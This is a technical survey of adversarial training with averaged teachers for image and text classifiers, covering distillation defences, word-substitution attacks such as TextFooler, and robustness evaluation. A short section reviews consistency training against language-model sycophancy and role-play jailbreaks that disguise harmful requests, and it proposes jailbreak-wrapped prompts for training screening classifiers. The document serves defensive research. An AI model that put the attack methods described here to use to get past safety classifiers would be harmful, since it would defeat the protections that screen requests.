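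Here the teacher and student had the same architecture, so the teacher's confidence could not come from features that the student lacked the capacity to learn. The most likely source is memorisation. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes the bad teacher has learned a real feature, but the gradient depends only on the target's confidence.

The warning about confident targets should therefore apply to an averaged teacher. While the student is still uncertain about a difficult image, its average will be too, so the target is harmless. If the student later memorises the image, the average will come to resemble the overfitted checkpoint. One could freeze the teacher when its robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. The self-distillation result gives some support for this, but it involved a new student trained from scratch, so it doesn't show what would happen to a student halfway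 through training.

The theory also gives a reason to doubt ADR's correction for wrong predictions. When the teacher prefers the wrong class, ADR shifts the label towards the one-hot true label. Some of these images will be ones the student cannot learn robustly, and the theory implies that an uncertain target is better for them. An experiment could test this by replacing the corrected label on those images with a nearly uniform one.

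Transferability should be less of a problem with an averaged teacher, because its weights are usually close to the student's and an attack on the student should also affect the teacher. If so, most images would count as transferable, and SAAD's weighting would make less difference. Lee and Chung tested only fixed teachers, so this is still a prediction. Measuring the entropy would take an extra pass through the teacher, because PGD-AT+MT and ADR run it only on clean images.

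### When labels are scarce

With few labels, the teacher has to supply targets for the unlabelled images, so its clean accuracy matters more. Yang and colleagues (ICCV 2023) used a separate teacher trained with semi-supervised learning. The earlier figures support this choice. Laine and Aila's Π-model had a clean test error of 12.4% with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, while a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT+MT on all 50,000 labels had an error of 16.4%. An averaged teacher that learns from attacked images and few labels would presumably do worse still.

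The semi-supervised teacher does not need to be robust because it classifies only clean images, while the student still trains on attacked ones. If the teacher's predictions are confident and correct, the training is practically PGD-AT with the missing labels filled in. As in PGD-AT, confident targets do not prevent robust overfitting, so the developer still needs early stopping or softer targets. An averaged teacher could replace the semi-supervised one once the student is accurate enough, but the developer would need to test this combination separately.

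### Fine-tuning CLIP

CLIP is a pretrained model that compares an image with short descriptions of the possible classes and picks the best match, so it can classify images from data sets it was not trained on. Adversarial fine-tuning on a single data set can damage this general ability. A frozen copy of the original model keeps the ability, but an averaged teacher protects it only briefly, because the teacher loses it along with the student. With η = 0.999 and batches of 128, the pretrained weights make up 46% of the average after one epoch on the 100,000 images of TinyImageNet-200 and 2% after five.

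Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, use an ordinary CLIP as the fixed teacher because adversarially training a large one would take too much compute. They observed that a CLIP model keeps most of its accuracy on adversarial examples made against a CLIP of a different architecture with a perturbation budget of 1/255. They train the student to match the teacher's predictions on adversarial examples made against the student.

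A fixed teacher alone did not preserve CLIP's general ability. When one CLIP learned in this way from a more powerful one, its clean accuracy on Food101, a data set of food photographs, fell from 75% to 61%. Fu and colleagues therefore added a warm-up with a low learning rate, in which the student matches the teacher's predictions on clean images. During the warm-up they keep a moving average of the student's weights, starting from the pretrained model, with a decay rate of 0.9 per epoch. In the main stage, which uses a higher learning rate, every epoch begins from an equal mix of the latest weights and this average. They report better robustness and clean accuracy across 15 data sets. The frozen CLIP supplies the targets, while the average only pulls the student's weights back towards the pretrained model.

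This choice of teacher seems to contradict the findings on transferability, because CLIP would count as an ineffective teacher if the student's attacks hardly affected it. The smaller budget may explain the difference. When Lee and Chung reduced the budget on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 2/255, the number of unlearnable images fell from 5,217 to 38, and the robust accuracies of students from four different teachers came within two points of each other, so a confident teacher may do little harm at 1/255.

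### Choosing a teacher

A fixed teacher is the better choice if a suitable one already exists. It must be trained on the same classes, be robust to the same kind of attack, and make low-confidence predictions on the images that the student cannot learn. Such networks exist for CIFAR-10 but usually not for a developer's own data set, and training one takes a lot of compute. In the timings of Wu and colleagues, an epoch of PGD-AT took seven times as long for a WRN-34-10 as for a ResNet-18. A developer who is already training the largest network their hardware allows has no stronger teacher available, so an averaged one is the natural option.

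Training time and memory use with a fixed teacher depend on the method. At the speeds Lee and Chung measured on one graphics card, a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run takes about 11 hours with ARD, 18 with RSLAD, 41 with SAAD and 171 with IGDM. Memory use was 4.7 GB for ARD and RSLAD and over 26 GB for SAAD and IGDM, which need gradients through the teacher. With an averaged teacher, a ResNet-18 run takes under five hours on similar hardware. ARD or RSLAD with a well-chosen teacher is the sensible starting point before trying a more elaborate method.

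If most images have no labels, a semi-supervised teacher is likely to give more accurate targets than an average of adversarially trained students. If the student starts from a pretrained model whose general ability matters, the developer should keep a frozen copy as a reference and check clean accuracy on data sets outside the fine-tuning set. Averaging the student's weights is worth trying with either kind of teacher. It raised the ARD student taught by the confident WRN-28-10 from 40.79% to 46.12%, a larger gain than any earlier distillation method achieved with that teacher without averaging.

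## Applying the method to text classifiers

Researchers have barely tried the averaged teacher as a defence for text classifiers. SMART, a method for fine-tuning language models, has an averaged teacher but matches the student to it only on clean text. The method closest to PGD-AT+MT trains the student on attacked text, but its teacher never changes. Text also poses a problem that images do not, because an attacker has to change the words themselves, while many developers train on small changes to the numbers that represent words. This training gives inconsistent protection against word changes.

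### Small changes to words

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a vector of several hundred numbers, called its embedding. PGD cannot act on the text directly because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot change by a small amount. Developers can work around this in two ways.

One option is to perturb the embeddings and leave the text unchanged. For example, if the embedding of "good" began with (0.31, −0.12, 0.05), PGD with a budget of 0.01 per value could change those values to (0.32, −0.13, 0.06). The attack then works as it does on images. But the new vector almost never belongs to a real word, so no attacker could type the input the model trains on.

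The other way is to substitute words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review that reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" reversed a classifier's prediction of whether the review was positive.

Every substituted text is a real input, but there are far too many to try. With n substitutes for each of m words, there are (n + 1)^m possible texts. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of 6^108, or about 10^84, for the film reviews in the IMDB data set. For SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one short sentence follows from another, the average is only about 1,800.

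TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, therefore searches greedily. It needs only the classifier's output scores, so gradient masking does not stop it.

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct class falls. The words with the largest falls go first, and common words such as "the" drop out.
2. For the next word on the list, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and that leave the sentence's meaning similar enough, according to a separate sentence encoder.
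3. If any substitute changes the predicted class, it uses the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it uses the one that most lowers the correct class's score and returns to step 2.

This attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB by changing 6.1% of the words. On SNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

The similarity threshold replaces ε, but it is a weaker guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Human judges gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs, so some of the attack's successes may have changed the correct label.

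### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, set out to improve fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a language model trained on a very large amount of general text and trains it further on a small labelled data set. Their main aim was to stop the model from overfitting the small data set, though they also tested its robustness. In the notation used for the image methods, the objective is

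$$\min_{\theta_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f(x;\theta_s), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x';\theta_s), f(x;\theta_s)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x;\theta_s), f(x;\theta_t)\big) \Big],$$

where x is the sequence of embeddings and D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. (The original paper writes λ_s and μ for the weights β and λ, and β for the decay rate.) Jiang and colleagues set β to 1, 3 or 5 and λ to 1.

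The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean text. The second, the adversarial smoothness penalty, is the TRADES penalty with a symmetric distance, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. It belongs to the same line of work as virtual adversarial training.

The third is the Bregman proximal term, which penalises updates that change the model's predictions on clean text too much. In the basic version, θ_t is the weights from the previous iteration. The momentum version replaces them with an exponential moving average, which Jiang and colleagues note is the same as the mean teacher method. They use η = 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards.

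The next table shows which network sees which input.

| Loss term | One prediction | The other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT+MT, consistency loss | Student, attacked input | Averaged teacher, clean input |
| TRADES, penalty | Student, attacked input | Student, clean input |
| SMART, smoothness penalty | Student, attacked input | Student, clean input |
| SMART, proximal term | Student, clean input | Averaged teacher, clean input |

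SMART is related to the image method, but it never directly compares the student's prediction on an attacked input with the teacher's prediction. The two are linked only indirectly, because if the student's attacked prediction is close to its clean one, and its clean one is close to the teacher's, then the attacked prediction is close to the teacher's too. SMART's attack also does not search for the perturbation that moves the student's prediction furthest from the teacher's, and the hard label applies only to clean text.

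Its attack is also much weaker than PGD-10. It takes one step of size 10⁻³ from a slightly noisy starting point, with ε = 10⁻⁵. Because the step size is a hundred times ε, almost every value whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest ends up at the limit, much as in the fast gradient sign method.

The printed SMART algorithm contains an error. It stores the weights from before the last inner update, and since Jiang and colleagues use a single inner update, a literal implementation would never change the model. SMART returns the student, whereas PGD-AT+MT returns the teacher, so none of SMART's gains come from testing with averaged weights.

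Fine-tuning runs are short, so the averaged teacher keeps much of its starting weights. RTE, a small data set for the same kind of task as SNLI, has 2,500 training examples. With batches of 32, six epochs take about 470 steps, fewer than the half-life of 693 steps at η = 0.999, so the starting weights would still make up about 63% of the teacher at the end. On a data set this small, the teacher mostly keeps the student near the pretrained model rather than giving it a better target. This fits the stated purpose of the proximal term, which is to retain what the model learned before fine-tuning.

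The ablation removes each term separately from a fine-tuned BERT. All scores are on clean test data. They are accuracies, except for MRPC, where they match the F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) in the paper's main results.

| Data set | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | SMART without the smoothness penalty | SMART without the proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
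| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

Removing the smoothness penalty lowers scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Removing the proximal term, and with it the averaged teacher, lowers them by at most 0.2. On RTE, either term alone gives nearly all of the 7.7-point gain, so the two seem to have largely the same effect there, unless some of the gain comes from another part of the training recipe. No run keeps the proximal term but replaces the average with the previous weights, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of averaging.

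To test robustness, Jiang and colleagues used Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a data set of sentence pairs that people wrote over three rounds to fool the language models of the time. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, had 51.9% accuracy on the development set after ordinary fine-tuning on ANLI and 57.1% with SMART. With three more data sets added to the training data, the scores were 53.7% and 57.1%. (The paper lists both baselines as test results in its table but treats them as development results in its text.) SMART improved accuracy on these hard examples, but ANLI is fixed and was written to fool other models, so a good score on it does not show that the model would withstand an attack designed against it.

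### Choosing the worst word

Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, keep the smoothness penalty and replace the embedding perturbation with real words. Their method, VAT-D, picks a quarter of the tokens at random and asks a masked language model, which fills in blanks, for the ten likeliest words at each position. It then chooses the candidate that should increase the loss most:

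$$\hat{x}_m = \arg\max_{w} \; \big(e(w) - e(x_m)\big)^{\top} g_m,$$

where e(w) is the embedding of candidate w, x_m is the original token and g_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding. One gradient computation scores every candidate at every position, which avoids TextFooler's many queries.

As in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the original input. TRADES avoids this problem by adding a small random displacement to the input, but a word cannot be displaced this way. Park and colleagues instead sharpen the target by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 0.5, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes the target (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). The model's prediction then differs slightly from the target even on the original text, so the gradient is no longer zero.

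Park and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on ANLI and reached 57.9% on the test set with VAT-D, compared with 56.9% with SMART. VAT-D has no averaged teacher, so perturbing inputs with real words seems to matter at least as much as SMART's proximal term.

The source of the gain is clearer when labels are few. On AG News, a four-class set of news articles, BERT trained with ten labelled articles per class was 79.4% accurate. Virtual adversarial training on embeddings raised accuracy to 82.3%, and VAT-D raised it to 86.2%. Picking one of VAT-D's ten candidates at random, instead of the worst one, gave 83.8%, so choosing the worst added 2.4 points. With 2,500 labels per class, VAT-D led ordinary training by only 0.7 points. Similarly, the mean teacher's advantage on images disappeared once labels were plentiful.

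### A clean-text teacher for attacked text

A brief search found no confirmed example of training a text classifier so that its class probabilities on attacked text match an averaged teacher's on clean text. Contrastive defences are similar, but they match internal representations instead of class probabilities. They train a model to give two versions of a text similar representations and different texts dissimilar ones. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) is based on the assumption that a substituted word fools a classifier when it moves the text's representation a long way.

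RIFT, the method of Dong, Lin and colleagues, is the closest match to PGD-AT+MT in how it arranges inputs. In both, the student receives the attacked text and the teacher receives the clean text, but RIFT's teacher is the original pretrained model, which stays frozen. This teacher has no classification layer for the task and cannot supply class probabilities, so RIFT compares the two models' features instead. Its loss trains the student to produce features for an attacked text that are closer to the teacher's features for the clean version than to those for other texts of the same class. RIFT adds this loss to a TRADES objective.

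The frozen teacher is meant to keep the student from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Dong, Lin and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from the pretrained model during adversarial fine-tuning. They found that the distance kept growing and that a heavier robustness penalty increased it. An average of the student's weights would also drift away from the pretrained model, as it does when a developer fine-tunes CLIP.

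The table gives accuracy under two word-substitution attacks, Genetic and PWWS, on 1,000 test examples.

| Data set and model | Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | Genetic | 38.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| IMDB, BERT | PWWS | 40.7% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | Genetic | 42.1% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | PWWS | 45.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% |
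| SNLI, BERT | Genetic | 40.1% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| SNLI, BERT | PWWS | 19.4% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | Genetic | 43.4% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | PWWS | 20.4% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

The frozen teacher adds 0.9 to 3.2 points to adversarial fine-tuning, about as much as a teacher's targets add on CIFAR-10. Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training. With BERT, RIFT also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 78.1% to 78.3% on IMDB and from 79.4% to 80.4% on SNLI, but these scores are still low. Jin and colleagues' BERT reached 90.9% on IMDB with ordinary fine-tuning, so this kind of robustness seems to lower clean accuracy by more than ten points.

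An averaged teacher would be easy to test in place of the frozen one. For a run as short as the one on RTE, η = 0.99 would be better than 0.999. The controls would be a run with λ = 0 and a run whose teacher is a frozen copy of the student, saved once the student has learned the task.

### Whether embedding training stops word substitution

The easiest defence to build perturbs embeddings, but attackers substitute words, so we need to know how well perturbing embeddings protects against word substitution. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT in several ways and attacked each version with TextFooler and three other substitution attacks. The smoothness penalty they tested uses the same idea as SMART's. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. MR is a set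 of single-sentence film reviews.

| Training | TextFooler, MR | TextFooler, IMDB | Mean of four attacks, MR | Mean of four attacks, IMDB | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1% | 80.6% | 62.0% | 63.8% | 93.5% | 79 |
| Embeddings, PGD-AT | 87.8% | 94.7% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 158 |
| Embeddings, smoothness penalty | 88.6% | 91.5% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 93.2% | 163 |
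| Word substitution (BERT-Attack) | 79.3% | 72.8% | 56.1% | 52.6% | 92.6% | 1,495 |
| Back-translation | 72.8% | 45.9% | 56.5% | 41.6% | 93.4% | 211 |

Both kinds of embedding training made BERT easier to fool with TextFooler, but they helped against A2T, an attack that uses the gradient to pick which word to replace. On IMDB, PGD-AT cut A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0%. A developer who tested only with A2T would have missed the increased vulnerability to TextFooler. Embedding training also gave the best clean accuracy on both data sets.

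Training on word substitutions protected better but took about 19 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Back-translation, which paraphrases the training texts by translating them into another language and back, did best on IMDB. It uses no attack and took less than three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It should be one of the baselines for any averaged teacher on text.

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, got a better result from embedding training, using RoBERTa and a one-step attack on the embeddings. They also tried prompt-based tuning. Fine-tuning normally adds a new classification layer with random weights, but prompt-based tuning appends a phrase such as "This movie is", followed by a blank, and reads the class from the words the model puts there. All the weights still train on the full data set. The next table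 gives accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 (film reviews), AG News and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

| Training | SST-2 | AG News | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classification layer | 40.2% | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| New layer, embedding attack | 44.0% | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| New layer, FreeLB++ (multi-step embedding attack) | 43.4% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| Prompt | 46.9% | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Prompt, embedding attack | 53.8% | 62.7% | 52.2% |

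Prompt-based tuning without adversarial training beat both forms of adversarial training on all three data sets, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Adding the embedding attack to the prompt gained another 7 to 11 points. The two studies differ in model, data and the size and number of attack steps, so it is unclear why embedding training helped against TextFooler in one and hurt in the other. Even in the favourable results, the classifier got more than a third of attacked texts wrong.

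Raman and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of ordinary fine-tuning to the new, untrained layer it adds. Adding untrained weights to the prompted model sharply reduced its robustness, and prompting had no advantage without pretraining. RIFT's results are consistent with this, since keeping pretrained features also helped. The untrained layer poses a difficulty for an averaged teacher, because the teacher's average includes it early in a short run.

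The shape of the region the embedding attack may search probably also matters. The adversarial fine-tuning in the RIFT experiments also perturbs embeddings, but it moves each word's embedding only to weighted averages of its allowed substitutes' embeddings, so the perturbations point towards real words. That training raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack from 38.1% to 74.8%. The test favoured the defence because the attacks drew on a standard list of substitutes of the kind it trains on. An attacker with a different list might do better.

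Retraining on a fixed batch of TextFooler's examples does little to protect a classifier from the attack, because the attack finds new examples that fool the retrained model. When Jin and colleagues added such examples to BERT's training data, its accuracy under the attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

### Consistency training of language models

Recent work on large language models applies the same idea to whole prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues pair a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds a misleading cue. The cue may be the user's wrong answer to a question, which can lead the model to agree, or a jailbreak, such as a role-play that disguises a harmful request. They train the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one.

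They compare two ways to train this. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers every clean prompt, and one epoch of fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answers to the wrapped prompts. Activation consistency training matches internal signals instead of answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{j,l}\, \big\| h_{j,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}};\theta_s) - h_{j,l}(p_{\text{clean}};\theta_{\text{init}}) \big\|^2,$$

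where h is the signal at token position j and layer l, averaged over all layers and over the tokens with which both prompts end. No gradient passes through the clean side.

Both methods use a fixed teacher, which is the model with its weights from before this training, θ_init. This is equivalent to an averaged teacher with η = 1. With a fixed teacher, the first method needs the model to write out its answers only once, while a moving teacher would need new answers throughout training. The second method needs only a forward pass per clean prompt, so trying an averaged teacher there would take little compute.

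Irpan and colleagues found that the two methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, about equally, and that training on answers reduced jailbreaks more. Fine-tuning on answers from an older, weaker model generally did worse than using the model's own. This is a reason to take targets from a copy of the student, but it is not evidence that an averaged copy works better than a fixed one. They also prepare the wrappers in advance, without an inner attack that searches for the wrapper that most misleads the current model.

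In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) also use a fixed target. They train a small network on top of a frozen BERT to recover the embedding of a clean sentence from a version with randomly replaced, hidden or missing words. They measure how similar the embeddings stay, which is weak evidence of whether a classifier would resist an attacker.

The same pairs of prompts would suit a classifier that screens requests to a language model, because a harmful request remains harmful inside a jailbreak. If the classifier already judges plain requests well, a frozen copy of it can serve as the teacher. If its classification layer is new and untrained, it must first learn from labels until it is accurate enough for a frozen or averaged copy to be a useful teacher.

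## Testing the classifier against strong attacks

Two older defences resemble training with an averaged teacher. Defensive distillation trains a network on soft labels, and adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. Both looked robust until other researchers tested them with stronger attacks. These failures show that measured robust accuracy can be far too high when the attacks are weak, though they don't mean that an averaged teacher fails too.

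### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* uses two networks of the same size. The developer trains the first with its logits divided by a temperature T, then trains the second, with the same division, on the first network's soft labels for the training images. The second network runs without the division at test time. On handwritten digits, raising T from 1 to 100 cut an attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. The paper also reports that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

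Defensive distillation stopped the attack by making the gradients tiny, but it did not remove the adversarial examples. The distilled network is trained with its logits divided by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger to fit its labels. Without the division, it gives one class a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. They put the division back inside the attack and made two smaller changes to how it picks pixels, which raised its success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%.

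Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built three stronger attacks that fooled distilled networks on every image tested from two data sets. They also found that adversarial examples made against an ordinary network fool a distilled one if the ordinary network misclassifies them with high confidence. Making these examples requires no gradients from the defended network, so gradient masking cannot block this attack.

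ADR's temperature does not inflate the student's logits, because it applies only to the teacher. The standard distillation loss also divides the student's logits by the temperature, so switching to it would bring back a mild form of the problem.

### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added to the classification loss a penalty on the squared difference between a network's logits on a clean image and on its attacked version. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Their attacks were targeted, meaning each aimed at one particular wrong class, and took at most ten steps.

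Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. When the attacker would accept any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their 27.9% accuracy came from other, unreleased models, so these attacks did not strictly test the models behind that figure.

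Engstrom and colleagues point to two differences between logit pairing and adversarial training. Logit pairing applies the classification loss to clean images, and it trains against a targeted attack, which does not search for the worst case. They did not test the two differences separately, but Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied the share of attacked images in the classification loss. The table gives the robust accuracies they reported on Tiny ImageNet under a weak attack of 10 PGD steps and a strong attack of 400 steps from each of 100 random starts.

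| Classification loss uses | Weak attack, no pairing | Weak attack, pairing | Strong attack, no pairing | Strong attack, pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 3.9% | 17.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Half clean, half attacked | 25.1% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 25.5% | 25.4% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Training the classifier on attacked images mattered far more than pairing. When the classifier was trained only on clean images, pairing raised accuracy by 13.3 points under the weak attack but by only 0.4 points under the strong one. Adding pairing to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues also confirmed that training with untargeted attacks gives a more robust network than training with targeted ones.

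Pairing did sometimes help. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255, a network trained with pairing and clean images kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for full adversarial training. Results on one data set are therefore a poor guide to results on another.

PGD-AT+MT does not share these weaknesses. It applies the hard label only to attacked images, its training attack is untargeted, and that attack maximises the consistency loss along with the cross-entropy, whereas the attack in logit pairing leaves out the pairing penalty. This last difference may matter a great deal. TRADES, like logit pairing, applies its classification loss to clean images, but its attack maximises the penalty directly, and it has remained robust under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

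### Why PGD can overstate the gain from soft targets

Zhang and colleagues tested their networks with PGD-100, AutoAttack and C&W-100, which takes 100 PGD steps on a loss from Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The table shows how much adding the averaged teacher changed robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data set and network | Base method | PGD-100 | C&W-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
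| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 4.92 | 2.83 | 3.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.52 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 5.82 | 5.82 | 4.30 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 0.06 | −1.71 | 7.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | PGD-AT | 3.10 | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 2.38 | 3.04 | 2.89 |

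With PGD-AT as the base method, PGD-100 overstates the gain by 1.1 to 1.5 points compared with AutoAttack in three of the four cases. ADR's results on CIFAR-10 are similar, with gains of 2.31 points under PGD-100 and 1.57 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, PGD-100 never overstates the gain. This may be because TRADES already trains on a soft target, which gives the baseline a similar advantage.

The reason probably lies in the cross-entropy loss that PGD follows. With z for the logits, p for the probabilities and y for the true class, its gradient is

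$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Each term of the gradient pushes the image towards one wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. In a very confident network, all these weights are close to zero and the gradient vanishes, as it did in defensive distillation. Low confidence makes the weights larger, so it does not cause this failure, and PGD discards the size of the gradient anyway.

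Low confidence instead spreads the attack over too many classes. Suppose a network gives the true class 0.4, the runner-up 0.2 and each of eight other classes 0.05. The runner-up gets a third of the weight, and the rest goes to the eight much less likely classes. Tripling the logits would leave the network's decision unchanged but give the runner-up 89% of the weight.

The cross-entropy can also rise substantially without causing an error. In this example it starts at 0.92. A perturbation that lowers the true class's probability to 0.28 and gives every other class 0.08 raises the loss to 1.27, but the network still classifies the input correctly. Another perturbation, which gives the true class 0.38 and the runner-up 0.40, causes a misclassification with a loss of only 0.97. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would produce the first perturbation rather than the second.

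A margin loss avoids this by comparing the true class with its strongest rival:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. For the two perturbations above, it is −1.25 and +0.05, so it ranks them correctly. C&W-100 uses this loss. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and the ratio loss in AutoAttack removes that dependence. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with each loss on 43 networks and found an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the ratio loss. The averages include some broken defences, where the choice of loss matters most.

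Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this explanation, but it fits the results for PGD-AT+MT on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered its robust accuracy only from 56.25% to 55.71%, but replacing the cross-entropy loss with the margin loss lowered it to 52.30%.

On SVHN, the accuracy of TRADES fell from 60.63% under PGD-100 to 43.20% under AutoAttack, and that of TRADES with the averaged teacher fell from 60.69% to 50.68%. The margin loss does not explain these drops, because accuracy under C&W-100 was still 56.61% and 54.90%, respectively. The most likely cause is gradient masking in both networks, more severe in plain TRADES. Zhang and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined result, so we cannot tell which of its four attacks caused the extra errors.

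### A test procedure

A developer can test a finished classifier in this order, which puts the cheap and most informative checks early:

1. Attack the network that users will get. For PGD-AT+MT this is the teacher, with its batch-normalisation statistics fixed as they will be in use. Any preprocessing belongs inside the attacked function, so that the budget still refers to raw pixel values.
2. Run AutoAttack on the whole test set and record what each of its four attacks achieves. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fools many images that survived the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably misleading.
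3. Raise the budget until robust accuracy reaches zero. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing.
4. Add steps and random restarts, and try several step sizes. Robust accuracy should soon stop falling.
5. Try a gradient-free attack with a larger query limit than AutoAttack's, and then an adaptive attack.
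6. Repeat the main tests with larger budgets and with other measures of the perturbation's size. If the limit is a Euclidean length of 0.5, for example, an attacker can change a single colour value by half its range, which is 16 times the usual budget.

A low score in the last step does not refute a claim about 8/255, but it tells the developer how far the protection extends.

Logit squeezing shows why the fourth step matters. Kannan and colleagues proposed this defence, which penalises large logits and takes less compute because it needs no adversarial training. On handwritten digits, Mosbach and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 70.6% with the usual 40 PGD steps and 39.0% with more and larger steps. With 10,000 restarts, its accuracy fell to 5.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 88.0% under the same attack.

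Gradient-free attacks can reveal masking without measuring its full extent. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone, lowered the logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 54.1%, 16.5 points below the default PGD result. For the adversarially trained network, the difference was only 2.3 points. The larger gap was a clear warning of masking in the logit-squeezing network, but PGD with restarts lowered its accuracy much further, to 5.0%.

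An adaptive attack on an averaged teacher should be fairly simple to design. The deployed teacher is an ordinary network with no random or non-differentiable component to work around, so the attacker can concentrate on the loss and the starting point. One option is to target each wrong class in turn with a margin loss, starting from perturbations that already fool the student or a separate PGD-AT network. Another is to follow the average gradient of several saved students, in case the teacher's own gradients are misleading. Either attack succeeds only if the teacher misclassifies the resulting input.

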